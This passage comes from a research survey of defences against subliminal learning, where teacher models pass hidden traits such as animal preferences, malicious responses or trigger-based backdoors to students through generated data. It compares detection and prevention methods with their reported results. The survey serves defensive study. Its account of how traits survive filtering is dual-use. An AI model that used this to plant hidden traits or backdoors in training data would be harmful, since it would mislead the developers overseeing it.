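- The trait pushes every update in the same direction, and much more evenly than any skill does.
- The strength of the trait does not rise and fall with any skill, as it would if the model needed the trait to do the task.
- The parts of the updates that are peculiar to single datasets roughly cancel when the researcher averages them.

With m updates, the method computes

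Δ̄ = (1/m) Σ_j Δ_j

S = (1/m) Σ_j (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the mean update, and the scatter matrix S measures how much the updates vary in each direction. If the trait and the skills vary independently, multiplying by the inverse of S divides the mean contribution of each by its variance, so small but steady contributions get more weight than large but uneven ones.

The table gives an invented example with four datasets, one trait and one skill. The entries show how far each update moves in the trait and skill directions.

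| Dataset | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.75 |

The mean update, (1, 3), points mostly towards the skill. Dividing it by the variances gives (100, 0.75), which points almost entirely towards the trait. This result depends heavily on the trait entries varying little. If they were 1.9, 0.1, 1.9 and 0.1, their mean would still be 1, but their variance would be 0.81, and the estimate would be about (1.2, 0.75), a mixture of trait and skill.

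A real LoRA update has about 20 million entries, and nine updates are too few to estimate how much most directions vary. So the researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of S, which makes it invertible and lets them do the calculation with a nine-by-nine matrix.

They needed many carriers to test the method, so they added seven new tasks to the familiar numbers, code and maths reasoning. In five of these, the teacher continued lists of names, colours, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. In the other two, it answered common-sense questions with reasoning or summarised news stories. Animal preferences transferred through all seven, and also through maths reasoning, which the original study had used only for misalignment. When students trained on maths or common-sense reasoning, the preference showed clearly only if the test question also asked them to reason first. This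 fits Nief and colleagues' finding that students show a trait most readily in a context like the one they trained in.

To test STIFLE on a task, the researchers computed û from the other nine tasks' updates and then removed that direction from the student they had left out:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

At α = 0 the student is unchanged, and at α = 1 its update has no component along û. The researchers report that, for each task they left out, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance. Because û came from the other tasks, this is good evidence that the updates share something related to the trait. The evidence on performance is weaker, because the test for lists checked only whether the student still followed the required format, and code had no performance test.

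Identifying the trait takes much larger values of α. When α was between about 5 and 8, students mentioned the teacher's animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Someone who didn't know the trait could notice this. At still larger values, the output became incoherent. Students mentioned the animal even though any α above 1 reverses their movement along û, which might have been expected to make them avoid it. The direction may therefore have more to do with the animal as a topic than with liking it.

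STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no unusual trait, and the researchers did not report a test with a neutral teacher. They used only Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, and gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task. They argue that the method fails mainly for traits that transfer too unevenly to be a serious concern. That argument is less convincing for a backdoor, which could do harm even if it affects only the updates from datasets that contain its trigger. The researchers leave such conditional traits to future work.

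### Reading a trait from one trained model

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a method for a developer who has a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the training data. Its "weight lens" checks which words a LoRA update points towards. For each candidate word w, the researchers run the base model on phrases such as "This is a cat" and record its activations at the word. They subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length 1, which gives a word direction τ_w. The word's score is

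s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

where each ΔW_m is the update to a matrix that writes into the residual stream. The score is high if the update tends to push the model's activations towards or away from the word, whatever the input.

The researchers tested 30 students, each trained on 100,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for one of three animals or three colours. The lens ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. "Kitten" ranked first for the cat students, and "turquoise" for one teal student. Questioning the students would have been much less informative, since the trait ranked first for only five of them even when the researchers compared the probabilities of 30 possible answers with those of the base model. The lens also worked fairly well for students with higher LoRA ranks, placing the trait in the top ten words for all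 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256.

Some word ranks first for every model, so a high rank does not prove a hidden trait. The researchers therefore compared each student's scores with those of ten students of a neutral teacher. The comparison separated all the students with a trait from the neutral ones. A developer could do the same but would have to train comparable neutral students.

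The lens worked less well when the teacher hated something. For 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the top-ranked words were negative, such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing never reached the top ten. When the researchers added phrases such as "hate owl" to a shorter list of candidates, the right phrase ranked first for 11 of the 19. The method is therefore best suited to traits that have an obvious name. All these students also trained only on numbers. An ordinary update teaches many things at once, and words related to those other things might outrank the trait.

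### Using a teacher from a different base model

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher and a student with different base models. It greatly reduces transfer through number lists but is much less reliable for prose. The developer can take this precaution without knowing the trait, but needs to know the base model of both the teacher and the student, which a seller of synthetic data may not disclose. It can also rule out the most capable teacher available.

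Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) show in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a trait can transfer even when the training data is filtered. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on answers from a Qwen3 teacher whose system prompt was about loving owls, wolves or elephants. About 60% of the examples were general chat and 40% were olympiad maths problems. The researchers removed every answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related words, and any that a judge model flagged. The students still named the teacher's animal as their favourite 34% of the time, averaged over the three animals.

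Prasanna and colleagues call this subliminal learning, but subtle generalisation is a more likely explanation because the models came from different families and the chat answers were ordinary prose. Their results on prevention may therefore not fully apply to number lists.

### Changing the data

Prasanna and colleagues used this experiment to compare ways of blocking the preference while keeping the improvement in maths. Every student saw 16,000 training examples, counting repeats.

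| Training data | Animal preference | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| Requests paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set of examples worked best and required no knowledge of the trait. The researchers suspect that repetition lets the student memorise particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern across many of them, but have not confirmed this. This explanation fits earlier findings that new number lists strengthen transfer more than repeated ones. The maths result is less likely to generalise, because a developer who wants to teach a broad range of skills may need far more than 1,000 examples.

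The student's own base model did the paraphrasing. Rewriting the answers removed more of the preference than rewriting the requests, but it also lost some of the teacher's reasoning, especially when the model shortened long solutions. Replacing 5 to 20% of the teacher's examples with the original Llama model's answers reduced both the preference and the gain in maths. However, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a trait tied to a trigger.

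Masking divergence tokens removes much less of the training signal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Schrodi and colleagues eliminated most of the transfer this way, although Tang and Yen's student models kept a substantial part of the trait. Finding the tokens requires a second teacher with a contrasting trait, so the method is of little use against an unknown trait.

### Naming the trait during training

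In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the student with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt after training. The argument behind SALVE helps explain why this should work when the teacher's trait comes from a prompt. If the student has the same base model and trains with the teacher's exact prompt, its probabilities already match the teacher's, so on average it has nothing to learn from the data.

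*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a preliminary test on number lists from an owl-loving teacher. The original model named the owl in about 10% of answers, and a student trained without an inoculation prompt named it in about 25%. A prompt about loving birds did not prevent this increase, but every prompt that mentioned owls did, even one about hating them. This suggests that naming the right topic matters more than describing the teacher's attitude to it.

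Prasanna and colleagues also found that inoculation prompts need to be precise. They trained students with prompts ranging from meaningless text to an explicit love of owls. The prompts in between were a love of animals in general, a love of a fictional owl, and the word "owl" repeated three times. Transfer fell as the prompts became more specific, while the gain in maths hardly changed. Inoculation is therefore easy and effective against a trait the developer can name, but offers little protection against an unknown one. SALVE might supply a description of the unknown trait, though neither study tested the two methods together.

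### Removing a direction

A developer who can describe the trait can compute a steering vector for it and remove that direction from the model. Blank and colleagues found that this worked better on the teacher than on the trained student. However, it requires access to the teacher's activations while the teacher writes the data, which a buyer of finished text does not have. If the developer changes the student instead, the intervention must be applied every time the student runs.

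Liu and colleagues instead use corridor regularisation, which limits how far the student moves along a known trait direction during training. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task, and it consistently suppressed animal preferences in their main Qwen experiments. The student is then safe to run without further intervention, but the developer must still know the trait well enough to find its direction. These methods also depend on one direction accounting for most of the trait, which may not be true for every teacher.

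### Learning only what several sources agree on

Consensus decoding compares data from different sources, so the developer doesn't need to identify the trait. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer has bought datasets for the same task from several suppliers. The datasets should all teach the intended skill, but their hidden side effects should differ.

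The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. These copies then jointly write new answers to all the prompts, one token at a time, using a rule that favours tokens they agree on. One such rule takes the lowest probability that any copy gives each token. Another compares each copy with the base model and changes a token's probability only if every copy moved it in the same direction, using the smallest of those changes. Both rules then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Finally, the developer trains a fresh student on the new answers.

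Suppose the base model gives the digits 4, 7 and 9 probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One copy has learned a hidden preference that changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other copy is unchanged. Averaging the two would give 4 a probability of 0.45. The minimum rule gives scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so 4 is still well above its original 0.3. The comparison with the base model restores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 exactly, because no change appears in both copies.

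Narang and colleagues tested the approach with two copies of Qwen3-8B. They trained both on examples that ended with a joke. They also trained one on number lists from a teacher with a hidden preference for pandas, and the other on lists from a teacher with a hidden preference for eagles. They report that consensus suppressed the hidden preferences and kept the joke habit. Training a new student on the consensus answers preserved nearly all of this benefit and removed the need to run several models for every token after deployment.

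The method works only if the developer knows which examples came from which supplier, and if more suppliers teach the intended skill than share any one unwanted effect. The second condition could easily fail if several suppliers generate their data with the same commercial model, because that model's hidden traits would then look like agreement among the suppliers. The method also takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the developer must train one model per supplier and regenerate every answer.

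### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Must the trait be known? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Training data | Usually | Removed clues such as "Leo", but preferences still transferred |
| SALVE | Training data and a suitable model's weights | No | 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher, and the base model's weights | Only to choose how much to remove | Removed animal preferences that had passed through ten kinds of carrier |
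| Weight lens | Weights of the trained model and its base model | No, but it must match a candidate word or phrase | Ranked the trait first among 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students |
| Different base model | Ancestry of teacher and student | No | Blocked most transfer through numbers, but a Qwen teacher's filtered answers still affected Llama |
| Fewer unique examples | Control of training | No | Cut an animal preference from 34% to 2% |
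| Paraphrased requests | Training data | No | Cut the same preference from 34% to 22% at no cost in maths |
| Masking divergence tokens | Control of training and a contrasting teacher | In practice, yes | Removed most transfer through numbers, but less through prose |
| Inoculation prompting | Control of training | Yes, precisely | Prompts that mentioned owls blocked a preference for owls |
| Removing a steering direction | Teacher's or student's activations | Yes | Stopped nearly all transfer when applied to the teacher |
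| Corridor regularisation | Control of training and a known trait direction | Yes | Cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% |
| Consensus distillation | Datasets from several identified suppliers | No | Suppressed panda and eagle preferences but kept a shared joke habit |
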